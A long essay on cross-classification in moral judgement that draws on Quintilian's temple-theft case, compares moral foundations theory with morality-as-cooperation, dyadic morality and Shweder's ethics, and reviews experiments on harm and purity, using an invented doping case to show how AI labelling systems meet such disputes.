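# When one act falls under different moral categories: how an AI should proceed when the classification is disputed

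## What does it mean for one act to fall under different value categories?

People sort wrongs into kinds. Some hurt somebody, some cheat somebody, some betray a group, and some seem to defile something that should stay clean. The kinds overlap and their borders are vague, so two people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about which kind of wrong an act was. Lawyers and teachers of rhetoric studied such disagreements long before psychologists did. AI systems now face these disagreements too when people ask them to label conduct, apply rules and give advice.

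In a stock example from *Institutio Oratoria* (English translation 1920), the Roman teacher of rhetoric Quintilian describes a man who steals private money from a temple. His accuser charges him with sacrilege, but he admits only to theft. Both sides agree on what he took, where he took it from and whose it was, so another witness would not settle the dispute. They disagree about what "sacrilege" covers. The accuser defines it as stealing anything from a sacred place, while the accused defines it as stealing something sacred. The agreed facts make him guilty of sacrilege under the first definition but only of theft under the second.

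Quintilian explains that a definition can fail by being false or by being too narrow. The accused calls the accuser's definition false. The accuser can't call the accused's definition false, because stealing a sacred object plainly is sacrilege, so he can only call it too narrow and ask to add the words "or from a sacred place". Both men therefore accept the same clear cases and disagree about whether the category extends beyond them.

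The answer determines the penalty. In the version that the Greek rhetorician Hermogenes gives in *On Stasis* (second century AD), temple-robbery is punishable by death, while theft requires repayment of twice the sum.

This is a classroom case and shouldn't be read as a court report. People did commonly leave private valuables in temples for safekeeping, as Köster (2026) notes in *Stealing from the Gods*, but Köster finds no unambiguous evidence that anyone was prosecuted for sacrilege in roughly five hundred years of Roman history. According to *Sacrilegium in the Roman Law as the Theft of Holy Things* (1993), private goods left in a temple counted as possible objects of sacrilege until about AD 200, when a ruling of the emperors Severus and Caracalla left the owner only an action for theft. Roman law thus moved from roughly the accuser's definition of sacrilege to roughly the accused's,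 although the act itself had not changed.

### The issue of definition

Ancient teachers of rhetoric recognized this as a standard kind of dispute. Later tradition credits Hermagoras of Temnus, a Greek of the second century BC, with the first textbook that sorted legal cases by their "issue" (*stasis*), the point on which the two parties' claims contradict each other. Könczöl (2024), in *Aristotle on the Analysis of Legal Debates*, lists four kinds of issue. The parties may dispute whether the person did the deed (fact), what the deed was (definition), whether the person had a justification or excuse (quality), or whether the dispute can legitimately take place (jurisdiction or procedure).

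A modern dictionary entry, *Stasis*, illustrates the options with a man accused of stealing a moped. He can dispute the fact by saying he never touched it, or the definition by saying he borrowed it with permission. He can also plead that he was driving his grandmother to hospital, or ask what right the accuser has to judge him.

Hermogenes arranges the issues as a series of questions. The first is whether it is clear what happened. If the authorities catch a man burying a fresh corpse in a lonely place, it isn't clear, and the issue is one of fact. If the events are clear, the next question is whether the act lacks a feature that would put its description beyond doubt. In the temple case, the money wasn't sacred. If it had been, the man would clearly be a temple-robber, so the issue is one of definition. Where the description is complete, the issue is quality, meaning whether the act was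 just, lawful or advantageous. Objections to the trial are separate, since they concern whether a court should be considering any of these questions.

In book 1, chapter 13 of the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle remarks that a man will often admit an act but reject the prosecutor's label for it. He may admit that he took something but deny that he stole it, admit that he struck first but deny "outrage", or admit contact with the enemy but deny treason. A thief may deny sacrilege because the object was not consecrated. Könczöl reads the passage as anticipating the issue of definition, but holds that Aristotle never built the issues into a comprehensive system. For Aristotle, a blow is outrage only if the striker meant to insult the victim or gratify himself, and taking a thing is theft only if the taker means to keep it and injure the owner. Whether an act belongs in a category can therefore depend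 on a purpose that witnesses did not see.

Hermogenes works through a case in which a philosopher persuades a tyrant to abdicate and then claims the reward for tyrannicide. His opponent replies that tyrannicide means killing the tyrant, and the philosopher killed nobody. The philosopher answers that he ended the tyranny, which comes to the same thing. Each side then appeals to what the lawmaker intended, and the philosopher can add that ending a tyranny without slaughter is the greater service. The argument begins with the wording of the rule but soon turns to its purpose, which is where most of the difficulty lies in modern cases too.

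### Acts, categories and verdicts

The rhetoricians dealt in legal charges, but the same structure appears when the labels are moral ones. A few terms keep its parts separate.

An *act* is what someone did, including the circumstances and the purpose, described in words that both sides accept. Aristotle's pairs suggest using "took", for example, where "stole" would assume the classification in dispute. A *value category* is a class into which people put acts when they judge them, such as harm, fairness, loyalty or purity. Purity, which some authors call sanctity, covers acts that people think defile a body, a soul or something sacred. A *scheme* is a full set of value categories, with some account of what belongs in each.

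*Membership* is whether, or how far, an act belongs to a value category. *Weight* is how much a category counts towards the *verdict*, which is the overall judgement of the act or the response chosen to it. In the temple case, the accuser and the accused can agree completely about weight, both accepting that sacrilege deserves death and theft deserves double repayment. They disagree only about membership, that is, whether the act was sacrilege or theft, and the answer decides whether the accused is put to death.

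The phrase "the same act under different categories" can describe three quite different situations.

One act may belong to two categories of a single scheme. Hermogenes gives an example from the Athenian orator Demosthenes, who prosecuted a man named Meidias over an assault connected with a religious festival. Meidias maintained that the act was an assault and a private wrong, not a crime against the public interest. Demosthenes argued that it was both an assault and a public crime, and he needed both descriptions because without the assault there would have been no offence against the festival. Lying to a friend for money can likewise be both unfair and disloyal, and one person can hold both views without contradiction. This leaves open how the two categories combine into one verdict.

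Two schemes may also put the same act in different categories. Imagine a city whose laws punish theft but have no notion of sacrilege. Its citizens would classify taking the temple money as theft, and by their own standards they would be right. Only the Roman accuser has the category of sacrilege, so he and the citizens are not disagreeing about its boundary. Modern schemes differ in this way too. Moral foundations theory, from psychology, includes purity, while a rival scheme, morality-as-cooperation, does not.

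Two people may also use the same scheme but disagree about which acts belong in a category, as in Quintilian's case. Both men accept the law against sacrilege, but they disagree about what counts as sacrilege.

A *cross-classification conflict* occurs when two schemes, or two users of one scheme, put the same act in different value categories. An act that belongs to two categories at once, as in the prosecution of Meidias, creates such a conflict only when somebody denies that it belongs to one of them. A dispute between two schemes can look like a dispute between users of one scheme. Someone who says "that isn't sacrilege" may have a narrow idea of sacrilege or no idea of it at all, and each case needs a different answer.

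### The runner

In an invented present-day case, an amateur runner in a local league takes a substance that the runner knows the league has banned, and admits taking it. The runner ran no faster, no rival lost a place, and the runner had never expected the substance to help. It harmed no one, including the runner. The league's rules allow any response from a written warning to a season's suspension, and its committee asks its AI assistant to propose one.

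Suppose some members of the league see doping as a matter of fairness. They think it is wrong because it gives a runner an advantage over rivals who raced without the drug, and in this case there was no such advantage. The runner broke a rule, but what the rule exists to prevent did not happen and there is no result to correct, so a warning seems to them like enough.

Other members think of doping as a matter of purity. To them, the runner defiled the body or the sport, and the wrong was complete once the runner swallowed the substance. It doesn't matter to them that the runner gained no advantage, much as it didn't matter to Quintilian's accuser that the stolen money was privately owned, because he cared about where the theft took place. These members may well want the suspension, and the race times would not persuade them otherwise, because they never claimed that the times had changed.

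The sides agree on what happened, but each treats a different fact as the one that matters, so no laboratory test will settle their disagreement.

One could reasonably object to how the case sets up fairness. Every other runner put up with the ban, and it may be unfair to exempt oneself from a burden that everybody else carries, even when one gains nothing by it. Someone who holds this view has not moved over to purity. They share a scheme with those who read fairness more narrowly, and disagree with them about membership within it. If the league took the substance off its list tomorrow, later users would no longer be exempting themselves from a shared burden, so this complaint would lapse, but a member who objects to a defiled body would still object. The narrow reading, on which unfairness requires an advantage, gives the clearest contrast with purity, so it is the one to keep in mind unless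 a wider account of fairness is named.

### Why an AI system meets the problem

Developers and their customers use AI systems to tag messages, complaints and reports of conduct, and each tag requires a category. If the league's assistant has to mark each incident as "harm", "unfairness", "impurity" or "none", it can't stay neutral about the runner. Even "none" is a substantive answer, and some members would find it outrageous.

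Such systems also apply written rules, which cover more or fewer cases than their purposes require. Aristotle explains that lawmakers cannot list every size and kind of weapon, so they write in general terms. As a result, a man who strikes another while wearing a ring breaks the law against wounding with a weapon. Aristotle thinks he is really innocent, and calls the correction "equity". The runner's case is closely similar if the ban exists to stop unfair advantages, because the rule's words cover the runner but its purpose does not. If the ban exists to keep the sport clean, the two cases are not alike, and the runner is exactly the person the rule is about. An assistant that has the rule's text but no statement of its purpose cannot tell from the text which comparison is right.

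In a Roman court, two advocates each defended a definition, and a judge chose between them in the open. An assistant drafting a proposal about doping may hear from only one committee member, whose wording already suggests a category. Writing that somebody "cheated" suggests fairness, while writing that somebody brought drugs into a "clean sport" suggests purity. The assistant may simply continue in the same terms, which settles the category before anyone notices that there was a choice. The same model may also be drafting proposals for many other leagues, whose members classify doping in their own ways.

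Quintilian warned advocates who rely on definitions that a judge they have tied up in words "will still dissent in silence" unless they bring him into touch with the facts of the case. A league member who thinks of doping as defilement may respond in much the same way to a careful proposal about competitive advantage. The member may find no error in any step and still think the proposal misses what the runner did.

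## How do the main schemes of moral categories sort the same acts?

Members of the runner's league who call doping unfair or impure never had to define those categories. Psychologists and anthropologists have tried to define such categories and arrange them into complete schemes. Their purposes differed, and a scheme's purpose affects which categories it contains.

### What the schemes are for

Moral foundations theory is meant to explain why moral codes around the world are alike in some ways and different in others. *Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013) compares moral codes to cuisines, which vary enormously even though all tongues have the same few taste receptors. It proposes that moral codes likewise build on a few innate sensitivities, called foundations. The original five are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. On this account, each evolved in response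 to a problem that human ancestors faced repeatedly. For example, care helped them protect their children, and purity helped them avoid infectious disease.

Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph drew up the original five moral foundations from a handful of earlier works, and critics called the choice arbitrary. Graham and colleagues later answered with five criteria for inclusion. A foundation qualifies if people commonly use it to judge third parties, if the reaction is quick and emotional, if the concern is widespread across cultures, if infants or other primates seem prepared for it, and if it has a plausible evolutionary explanation. They think fairness meets all five very well, but concede that nobody had yet shown such preparedness for purity. They also regard liberty, efficiency, ownership and honesty as serious candidates for the list.

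A later revision split fairness into equality and proportionality. For *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022) trained people to label online comments with the revised categories. Their manual defines equality as a concern for equal treatment and equal outcomes, and proportionality as a concern that people be rewarded in proportion to their merit.

Morality-as-cooperation has a stricter rule. Its supporters hold that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, and they take the list of problems from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's outcome depends on what the others do. Curry, Chesters and Van Lissa (2019), in *Mapping morality with a compass*, derive seven categories:

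- family, which covers help for genetic relatives;
- group loyalty, which covers coordination for mutual benefit;
- reciprocity, which protects exchange against free riders, meaning people who take a benefit without paying its cost;
- heroism and deference, the displays of strength and of submission that settle a contest without a costly fight;
- fairness, which covers the division of a disputed resource;
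- property, which covers respect for prior possession.

Curry and colleagues give a category only to conduct that solves a particular cooperation problem, which excludes purity and care. On purity, they argue that avoiding rotten fruit on a tree isn't a moral matter, while coughing in public without covering one's mouth is, because it puts other people at risk. On care, they point out that people approve of some harms, such as punishment and self-defence, when those harms support cooperation, so harm alone does not define a kind of wrong.

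*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) tested the list by searching the ethnographic records of 60 societies for moral judgements of the seven kinds of conduct. The search found 961 paragraphs that treated such conduct as good and one that treated it as bad. This is good evidence that people widely approve of cooperation. However, as the psychologist Paul Bloom objected in a comment published with the survey, it does not show that people make moral judgements only about cooperation.

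Dyadic morality, developed by the psychologist Kurt Gray and his colleagues, starts from the observation that people who condemn an act often see it as harmful too. They propose that every moral judgement rests on perceiving an agent who intentionally damages a vulnerable victim. The harm need only be perceived, and it can include damage to a soul. The theory treats other categories as "genres" of harm, much as rock and jazz are genres of music, so it offers no way for a second category to count as basic. Whether harm underlies every category is a separate dispute.

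The anthropologist Richard Shweder wanted to describe how people talk when they make moral arguments. Graham and colleagues summarize his scheme, which grew out of research in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar. In effect, it has a category for each distinct moral vocabulary. The ethic of autonomy uses concepts such as harm, rights and justice to protect individuals. The ethic of community uses duty, respect and loyalty to preserve institutions. The ethic of divinity uses purity, sanctity and sin to protect what is divine in each person from degradation.

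Alan Fiske, also an anthropologist, proposed four models that people use to conduct social relationships, and Rai and Fiske (2011) matched each to a moral motive: unity, hierarchy, equality and proportionality. On their view, classifying an act requires knowing the relationship between the people involved as well as the act's features. It matters, for example, whether the act supported the group against outsiders or disobeyed a superior's orders.

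Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values cover more than morality. They are broad aims that guide people's lives, such as security, tradition, achievement, pleasure and benevolence. Schwartz distinguishes them by the motivation each expresses and traces them all to the needs of the body, social interaction and groups. Someone's attachment to achievement may explain why they cheated, but it doesn't determine which kind of wrong cheating is.

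Haidt had worked with both Shweder and Fiske and wanted to combine their schemes, but found that they did not fit together neatly. Graham and colleagues attributed this to the schemes' different purposes, since Shweder was sorting moral talk and Fiske was analysing relationships.

Researchers use questionnaires to check whether people's answers cluster into a scheme's proposed categories, but the results do not settle which scheme is right about a particular act. Curry and colleagues' questionnaire paper reports that the five-category model of moral foundations theory fell short of the usual standard in several countries, scoring 0.88 in Italy and 0.68 in Korea and Sweden on an index where 0.9 counts as acceptable. Their own seven categories did better over four studies, the first of which used 1,392 British adults. The revised moral foundations questionnaire also has better measurement properties,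 according to *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review that covers its use in 19 countries. But these questionnaires mostly measure how much a category such as loyalty matters to respondents, and researchers decide beforehand which questions are about loyalty.

### Six acts in four schemes

The table classifies six acts under four of the schemes. It leaves out Schwartz's values, which don't classify wrongs, and the relational models, which can't be applied to an act until somebody specifies the relationship. An asterisk marks a cell where a scheme's developers, or researchers who apply it, classify that kind of act. The other cells are inferences from the definitions, and someone who knows the scheme well could dispute them.

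| Act | Moral foundations theory (revised) | Morality-as-cooperation | Dyadic morality | Shweder's three ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The runner's doping | Proportionality or purity | Reciprocity or deference | Harm, if the judge perceives a victim | Divinity or community |
| Stealing private money from a temple | Purity; no settled category for theft | Property* | Harm to the owner* | Autonomy or divinity |
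| Hiring a cousin over a better candidate | Breaches proportionality*; may honour loyalty | Honours family*; breaches fairness* | Harm to the rejected candidate | Breaches autonomy; may honour community |
| Reporting a colleague's fraud | Breaches loyalty; upholds proportionality | Breaches group loyalty or deference; good if it serves wider cooperation* | Harm to the colleague, or harm prevented | Breaches community; upholds autonomy |
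| Cutting up a national flag for rags | Loyalty or purity | Group loyalty | Harm, if the judge perceives a victim | Community or divinity |
| Eating one's dead dog | Purity* | No obvious place | Harm, if the judge perceives a victim* | Divinity |

Even the asterisks need care, because most concern a kind of act rather than the exact case. Curry and colleagues list theft as a vice of property but do not mention theft from a temple. Their survey includes a case close to the fraud, in which an employee disobeys her boss to report a crime. They say people will approve of an uncooperative act like this only when it serves a larger form of cooperation. The fraud involves a colleague rather than a boss, so loyalty may matter more than deference, but the same reasoning applies.

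The flag has no asterisks. In moral foundations theory it could go under loyalty, which includes patriotism, or under purity, which in Trager and colleagues' manual extends to the sacredness of objects. Its classification is less ambiguous in morality-as-cooperation, because a flag is a badge of membership and such badges help groups coordinate.

The runner's row is also entirely inferred. The labelling manual illustrates purity with the idea that the body is a temple which contaminants can desecrate, which is close to what some league members think. Proportionality fits less well, because the runner received no undeserved reward. In morality-as-cooperation, the wider complaint of unfairness, that everyone else put up with the ban, falls under reciprocity instead, because it is about free riding.

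Some researchers would question whether the runner's case requires a purity category. *Moral disciplining* disputes the view that the condemnation of apparently harmless pleasures, including drugs, must come from a purity system that did not evolve for cooperation. If that is right, a cooperation scheme might cover the objection of members who see the body as defiled, though they would probably not recognize their complaint in it.

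### Hiring a cousin

Suppose a manager hires a cousin over a better-qualified applicant. Under proportionality, merit should decide who gets the reward, so the hire is wrong. Trager and colleagues list nepotism among the vices of proportionality.

In morality-as-cooperation, helping relatives is a separate category, and its virtues include special obligations to kin. Under that category, the manager did something good, and turning the cousin away might have deserved criticism. The choice of category here changes the judgement from bad to good, whereas in the temple case it changed only how serious the wrong was.

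Each scheme can also support the opposite verdict. Moral foundations theory has no family category, but Trager and colleagues give "family" as an example of a virtue word for loyalty. *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* quotes a loyalty item from the older questionnaire about whether people should stand by family members who have done wrong. Someone using this scheme could therefore praise the hire as loyal.

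Morality-as-cooperation lists favouritism as a vice of fairness, but it is less clear that its definition of fairness covers the hire. Curry and colleagues explain fairness as a solution to bargaining over a resource that the parties can divide, and two applicants can't normally divide one job. The hire therefore belongs only to the family category if we go by the definition, but to both family and fairness if we go by the list of vices. Two careful users of the scheme could classify the hire differently while agreeing on everything the manager did.

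The relational models instead make this a choice between two relationships. The manager and the cousin may owe each other help as family, which is a matter of unity, but as an employer the manager should reward what each applicant can contribute, which is a matter of proportionality. Both relationships exist at once, and the list of four motives doesn't settle which one governs the appointment. The answer would probably differ between a small family shop and a government office.

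### Eating the dog

Suppose a family's dog dies in an accident, and the family cook and eat it at home, unseen by anyone else. Moral foundations theory would class this under purity. Graham and colleagues cite food taboos as evidence for that foundation, and one of the questionnaire's purity items is about whether people should avoid disgusting acts even when these harm nobody.

Of the seven categories in morality-as-cooperation, reciprocity comes closest to fitting the case. The act could count as ingratitude, a vice of reciprocity, if one thinks the family owed the dog something for its years of company. The other six fit less well. The dog was not a genetic relative, and it was the family's own property. The family betrayed no group, defied no superior, showed no cowardice and divided nothing that anyone disputed.

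Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban raised much the same difficulty in their commentary on the survey. They pointed to the prohibition in India on killing or eating cows, which they thought had nothing to do with cooperation. Curry and colleagues replied that people may regard cows as family, as symbols of the group, as deserving gratitude or as signs of wealth. At least the first and third of these explanations could also apply to a pet dog.

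This reply preserves the theory but doesn't help much with classification. Four possible explanations, offered after somebody has named the taboo, don't show how to classify the next one. Elsewhere in the reply, Curry and colleagues say that disgust becomes a moral matter only when it helps to solve a cooperation problem, such as the risk of infecting others. By that standard, the private meal doesn't seem to be a moral matter, and people who condemn it are a problem for the theory. Curry and colleagues accept that it remains to be seen whether cooperation can explain every moral phenomenon.

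An empty cell could therefore mean either that the act isn't wrong or that the scheme is incomplete. Someone who finds an empty cell needs to know which it means before concluding that the family did nothing wrong.

### Moral molecules

Supporters of morality-as-cooperation have since proposed that its seven categories combine like chemical elements into "molecules". Filial piety, for example, combines family with deference, and queuing combines fairness with respect for prior possession. These supporters give an example of each of the 21 possible pairs.

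Larger combinations are also possible. If each of the seven elements is either present or absent, there are 2⁷ − 1 = 127 combinations with at least one present. An act can also breach an element. Mutiny, for instance, combines loyalty among subordinates with disrespect for a superior. If each element can be absent, honoured or breached, the same count gives 3⁷ − 1 = 2,186 combinations.

The proposal mostly concerns general moral ideas, but it extends easily to single acts. Hiring the cousin then counts as both honouring family and breaching fairness, and reporting the fraud might count as both breaching group loyalty and serving wider cooperation. This removes one source of conflict, because two people who each insisted on a single label can both accept the compound label, provided that neither denies the other's element.

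The compound doesn't settle whether the act is right. The manager's critics and cousin can agree on the two elements but disagree about which should prevail. The general test, whether an act promotes cooperation, requires someone to decide whether the family's cooperation or the workplace's is larger. Commenting on the survey, the philosopher David Wong notes that Confucius told a son not to report his father's theft of a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi put righteousness above obedience to a father. Both thinkers recognized the two duties, but listing them would not have told the son what to do.

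Purity is not one of the seven elements, so none of their 127 combinations contains it, and combining elements does not change how the dog case is classified. Under the proposal, an idea that cannot be analyzed into the seven should prompt a search for a new element. If that element had nothing to do with cooperation, the theory would need a more fundamental revision.

Its supporters also admit that they have no exact method for deciding whether an idea is an example of a given molecule. They found an example for every pair, but they were looking for ideas that fitted, and finding them is not very surprising with so many possible combinations. The scheme also doesn't settle whether the cousin's appointment breaches fairness at all.

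### Where the mismatches come from

Some mismatches arise because one scheme lacks a category that another has. Morality-as-cooperation lacks purity, and *Less Is Moral* (Fu and Rizoiu, 2026) lists kin altruism, heroism and property rights as kinds that moral foundations theory does not capture. In the temple theft, morality-as-cooperation has a category for the theft but none for the sacrilege. Moral foundations theory covers the sacrilege under purity, but ownership is only a candidate foundation, and the older questionnaire mentions property only in an item about inheritance, which it places under fairness. Quintilian's accuser and accused could therefore each choose the scheme that has a category for the charge he prefers.

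In other cases, one scheme splits a category that another keeps whole. The clearest example is the division of fairness into equality and proportionality. Smith and Kurzban describe an economic game in which one player did three times as much work as the other. The harder worker thought it fairer to divide the money by work done, while the other thought equal shares fairer. The older scheme classifies both positions as views about what fairness requires, while the revised scheme classifies the first as an appeal to proportionality and the second as an appeal to equality.

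*Remapping the foundations of morality* reanalyses the older questionnaire and separates loyalty to clan from loyalty to country, so the cousin and flag cases would no longer share a category. It also separates purity from sanctity. *MoVa* (2025), a study of how to classify values in text, describes a collection of arguments that can be sorted into 54, 20, 4 or 2 values, depending on how much detail the user wants.

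Splits, where one scheme divides a category that another keeps whole, are usually the easiest mismatch to repair. Anyone can relabel "equality" or "proportionality" as "fairness" and lose only some detail. Going the other way requires looking at the act again, because "fairness" doesn't show which of the two the judge had in mind.

The hardest mismatches occur when categories from different schemes only partly overlap. Rai and Fiske's unity covers protecting the group from contamination, helping those in need and supporting the group's integrity. It therefore includes parts of purity, care and loyalty, but not all of any of them. A private concern with one's own bodily purity, for example, need not involve a group. Knowing that an act falls under either purity or unity does not tell you whether it also falls under the other. No table of equivalents can translate between such schemes, so someone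 has to classify each act again.

Shared words can hide these differences between schemes. *Problem of Purity* argues that researchers have no common understanding of what purity is. "Cheating" is the word a league member would most naturally use about the runner, but the schemes classify it differently. Graham and colleagues pair it with fairness, and Curry and colleagues list it as a vice of reciprocity. Trager and colleagues count it among the vices of loyalty, but also use the punishment of cheaters to illustrate proportionality.

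## Do people really put the same act in different categories?

Two schemes can classify an act differently even when no two people disagree about it, so experiments are needed to show whether ordinary people disagree. Most of the relevant experiments concern harm and purity. Few ask participants directly which category an act belongs to. Researchers more often ask how harmful, how impure and how wrong an act is, then check whether the wrongness ratings correlate more closely with the harm ratings or the impurity ratings. The method matters because the category people name may not be the one that best predicts how wrong they think the act is.

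### Suicide

Philosophers have long argued over whether suicide, if it is wrong at all, is wrong because it does harm or because it defiles something sacred. Rottman, Kelemen and Young (2014), in *Tainting the soul*, studied how ordinary people answer this question. They asked 174 American adults to read eight invented obituaries. Half the participants read that the deaths were by suicide and half that they were by homicide, with only that word changed. Participants then rated each death from 1 to 7 on several questions, including how morally wrong it was, how much harm it caused and, as the measure of purity, whether it had tainted the person's soul.

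The researchers used regression to estimate how well ratings of taint and harm each predicted wrongness when the other stayed fixed. For suicide, each extra point of taint went with 0.60 extra points of wrongness, while each extra point of harm went with only 0.23, which was too small to rule out chance. For homicide, ratings of harm predicted the most severe condemnation and ratings of taint did not.

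The taint question about suicide concerned the soul of someone who was both killer and victim, while the one about homicide concerned only the victim's soul. When Rottman and colleagues repeated the experiment and asked about the killer's soul, the pattern stayed the same. In a further study of 89 people, they split harm into harm to others, to oneself and to God. Taint again predicted condemnation, but none of the three harms reliably did so in the whole sample. Harm to others came close, and it did predict condemnation among men.

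Participants described their own views differently, rating suicide as far more harmful than impure. When the researchers offered two general reasons why suicide might be wrong, participants agreed more with the one about hurting other people (5.26 out of 7) than with the one about the sacredness and purity of the self (3.94). Yet how wrong they thought suicide was correlated strongly with their agreement with the purity reason (0.76) and hardly at all with their agreement with the harm reason (0.08). Taint predicted condemnation even among participants who were neither religious nor conservative.

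The category in which a person puts an act can mean two things. The *stated category* is the one the person gives as a reason, and the *operative category* is the one the person's verdict actually follows. If a member of the runner's league says that doping is unfair to the other runners, but remains just as opposed after learning that nobody lost a place, then fairness in the sense of competitive advantage was only the stated category.

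Kurt Gray, who helped develop dyadic morality, disputed the result. He objected that the researchers had excluded the fastest participants but not the slowest. Fast answers, he argued, are the most intuitive and so the most likely to show a link between harm and wrongness. He also thought the samples were too small to detect the effect of harm, and found one participant whose unusual answers strongly influenced one of the six studies.

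Rottman, Kelemen and Young (2014), in *Purity matters more than harm in moral judgments of suicide*, replied that people who rush through paid online surveys often haven't read them. Speed was also unrelated to how much harm participants saw, and the link between harm and wrongness was, if anything, weaker among the faster half. They then reanalysed the data with exclusion rules like those Gray had proposed. Across all six studies, ratings of purity accounted for 34.5% of the variation in condemnation and ratings of harm for 5.6%. They conceded that harm sometimes predicts condemnation of suicide, but maintained that it contributes much less than purity.

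The reply deals well with Gray's statistical complaints, but the percentages describe only differences between people. If nearly everyone thinks that suicide is very harmful, harm can't explain why some people condemn it more than others do, even if it is part of everyone's reason. The homicide results count somewhat against this explanation, because harm predicted condemnation there even though almost everyone rated homicide as extremely wrong. Still, the studies give better evidence about why Americans differ over suicide than about why they disapprove of it at all. The ratings were also collected together, so they can't show which judgment came first. Someone who already condemns suicide may conclude from this that it taints the soul.

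### Acts on oneself and acts on others

Homicide has a separate victim and suicide does not, and this difference may itself affect how people categorise the act. Chakroff, Dungan and Young (2013) varied it in *Harming Ourselves and Defiling Others*. They analysed answers from 331 Americans, each of whom read four short scenarios of a single type. The act was either harmful, such as a punch, or impure, such as contact with bodily fluids. The person did it either to someone else or to themselves, and either on purpose or by accident. The researchers measured harmfulness by averaging ratings of damage and anger, and impurity by averaging ratings of unnaturalness and disgust.

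Participants rated acts on other people as about equally impure (4.9 out of 7) and harmful (4.8), but rated acts on oneself as more impure (4.4) than harmful (3.9). The kind of act mattered much more than its target, with effect sizes of 0.25 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Doing something to oneself therefore makes it seem slightly more impure relative to how harmful it seems, but it doesn't make people see a punch as mainly impure.

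In this experiment, social conservatives judged acts on oneself more harshly than liberals did (4.1 against 2.9), while the two groups judged acts on others about equally. Whether the act was harmful or impure made no difference to the gap. Psychologists usually say that conservatives care more about purity than liberals do, but the two groups may partly be disagreeing about whether the things people do to themselves are anyone else's business.

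In a follow-up, *The relevance of moral norms in distinct relational contexts*, Dungan, Chakroff and Young (2017) asked 526 participants to imagine that they and a friend must each dip a hand into one of two buckets, and that the participant chose who got which. One bucket held painfully hot water that would not burn, and the other held a stranger's sterile urine. Participants thought choosing the urine for themselves was more wrong (4.37 out of 7) than choosing the hot water for themselves (3.31). When they chose for the friend, they thought the hot water was slightly worse, but the difference was too small to be reliable. The design was flawed because taking the urine oneself leaves the friend with the hot water. Dungan and colleagues fixed this in a second study with twenty separate acts and found the same pattern.

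Their third study varied both who acted and who was affected. Ratings of harm predicted wrongness equally well whether people acted on themselves or on others. Ratings of impurity predicted it about twice as strongly when people acted on themselves, with each extra point of impurity adding 0.58 points of wrongness, compared with 0.28 when they acted on others. This effect appeared when a person defiled their own body, whoever that person was, but not when a person was the victim of somebody else's impure act.

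Doping is hard to place in this scheme because the runner both put a substance into their own body and raced against rivals. A league member who focuses on the substance may see the act as a matter of purity, while one who focuses on the race may see it as a matter of fairness. This is conjecture, since neither set of experiments tested fairness, but it would explain how two people could read the same report and classify the act differently.

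### How often raters choose the same category

Asking people directly for a category is a simpler way to measure disagreement. Psychologists who work with moral foundations theory often use a standard set of 132 one-sentence scenarios chosen this way. For each candidate scenario, about 30 raters picked the main reason it was wrong from six foundations (the original five plus liberty) or chose "not morally wrong". A scenario stayed in the set only if at least 60% of raters picked the intended foundation and fewer than 20% picked any other single foundation.

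Raters were far from full agreement even on the surviving scenarios. An average of 69% chose care for the care scenarios, the lowest figure for any foundation. Some of the other 31% will have thought the act wasn't wrong, rather than choosing a rival category. But testing had already removed the acts that divided raters most, so these figures probably understate disagreement about acts that weren't selected for clarity. The set also leaves out flags and other sacred objects, because people may hold them sacred for reasons that belong to a different foundation.

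In a second test, several hundred people rated how wrong the scenarios were, and a statistical analysis grouped the scenarios that the same people tended to judge severely. Most fell into the expected groups, but four that raters had labelled unfair were also grouped with those about disrespect for authority. Three of these four showed children or students deceiving somebody in charge. Raters called the deception unfair, but here too the label didn't fully account for people's judgments, because how severely they judged it depended partly on how they felt about disobedience.

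### Harm in acts described as harmless

Supporters of dyadic morality think that people who call an act impure are mostly judging it by harm, which is the reverse of the finding about suicide. In *Harm Mediates the Disgust-Immorality Link*, Schein, Ritter and Gray studied acts that other researchers had called harmless, including gay marriage, blasphemy and various sexual acts. People who find such acts disgusting also tend to call them immoral. If disgust leads directly to condemnation, this link should remain after controlling for perceived harm. If people condemn what disgusts them because it seems harmful, the link should shrink or disappear.

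In three studies the link shrank, and in many cases it vanished. Schein and colleagues conclude that the people who condemned the acts never saw them as harmless. They give the example of Brahmins in India, who see harm in breaches of funeral rules because they believe the dead person's soul suffers. Most Westerners would think these breaches harmless.

This evidence has limits too. The researchers acknowledge that this kind of analysis does not strictly prove that perceived harm causes the condemnation. For gay marriage, they measured harm with a questionnaire about whether the world is a dangerous place, not by asking whether a particular marriage hurts anyone. They also found that the oddness of an act helped predict condemnation, which is a rival explanation.

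The two camps also disagree about whether people see harm before or after they condemn an act. If people condemn first and look for a victim afterwards, harm is only a justification. Rottman and colleagues cite experiments in which people found it harder to see harm in a harmless taboo violation when they were also doing another mental task, which suggests that finding harm takes effort. Schein and colleagues cite experiments in which people saw more suffering in children's faces within milliseconds of being reminded of such a violation, which suggests that they see harm without effort.

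Both camps could be right about the acts they studied. Most people agree that suicide does harm, so beliefs about harm do little to predict who condemns it strongly. People disagree sharply about whether blasphemy or a same-sex marriage harms anybody, so beliefs about harm can predict who condemns those acts. A regression tends to pick out whichever feature people disagree about. If that explains the results, neither shows that one category underlies all the others, and the category that people's judgments depend on has to be found separately for each act.

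It also means that nobody can make an act harmless just by calling it harmless. The runner's case is written so that the substance harmed no one, but a league member may still believe that younger runners will copy the runner and be harmed.

### Is purity one category?

The studies so far measured purity in different ways. Research on suicide measured it as taint to the soul, while the experiments on self-directed acts usually measured it as disgust, grossness or unnaturalness. If these measures aren't correlated, the studies weren't all about the same category.

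In *Is Purity a Distinct and Homogeneous Domain in Moral Psychology?*, Kollareth, Brownell and colleagues (2022) conclude that it is not. In their first study, 80 Americans judged acts that earlier researchers had used as examples of impurity. Six concerned bodily health, such as eating a chocolate bar from a dustbin or stepping barefoot in vomit. The other seven did not; they included signing away one's soul on a dare, writing "666" in a Bible and wearing a sweater that had belonged to Hitler.

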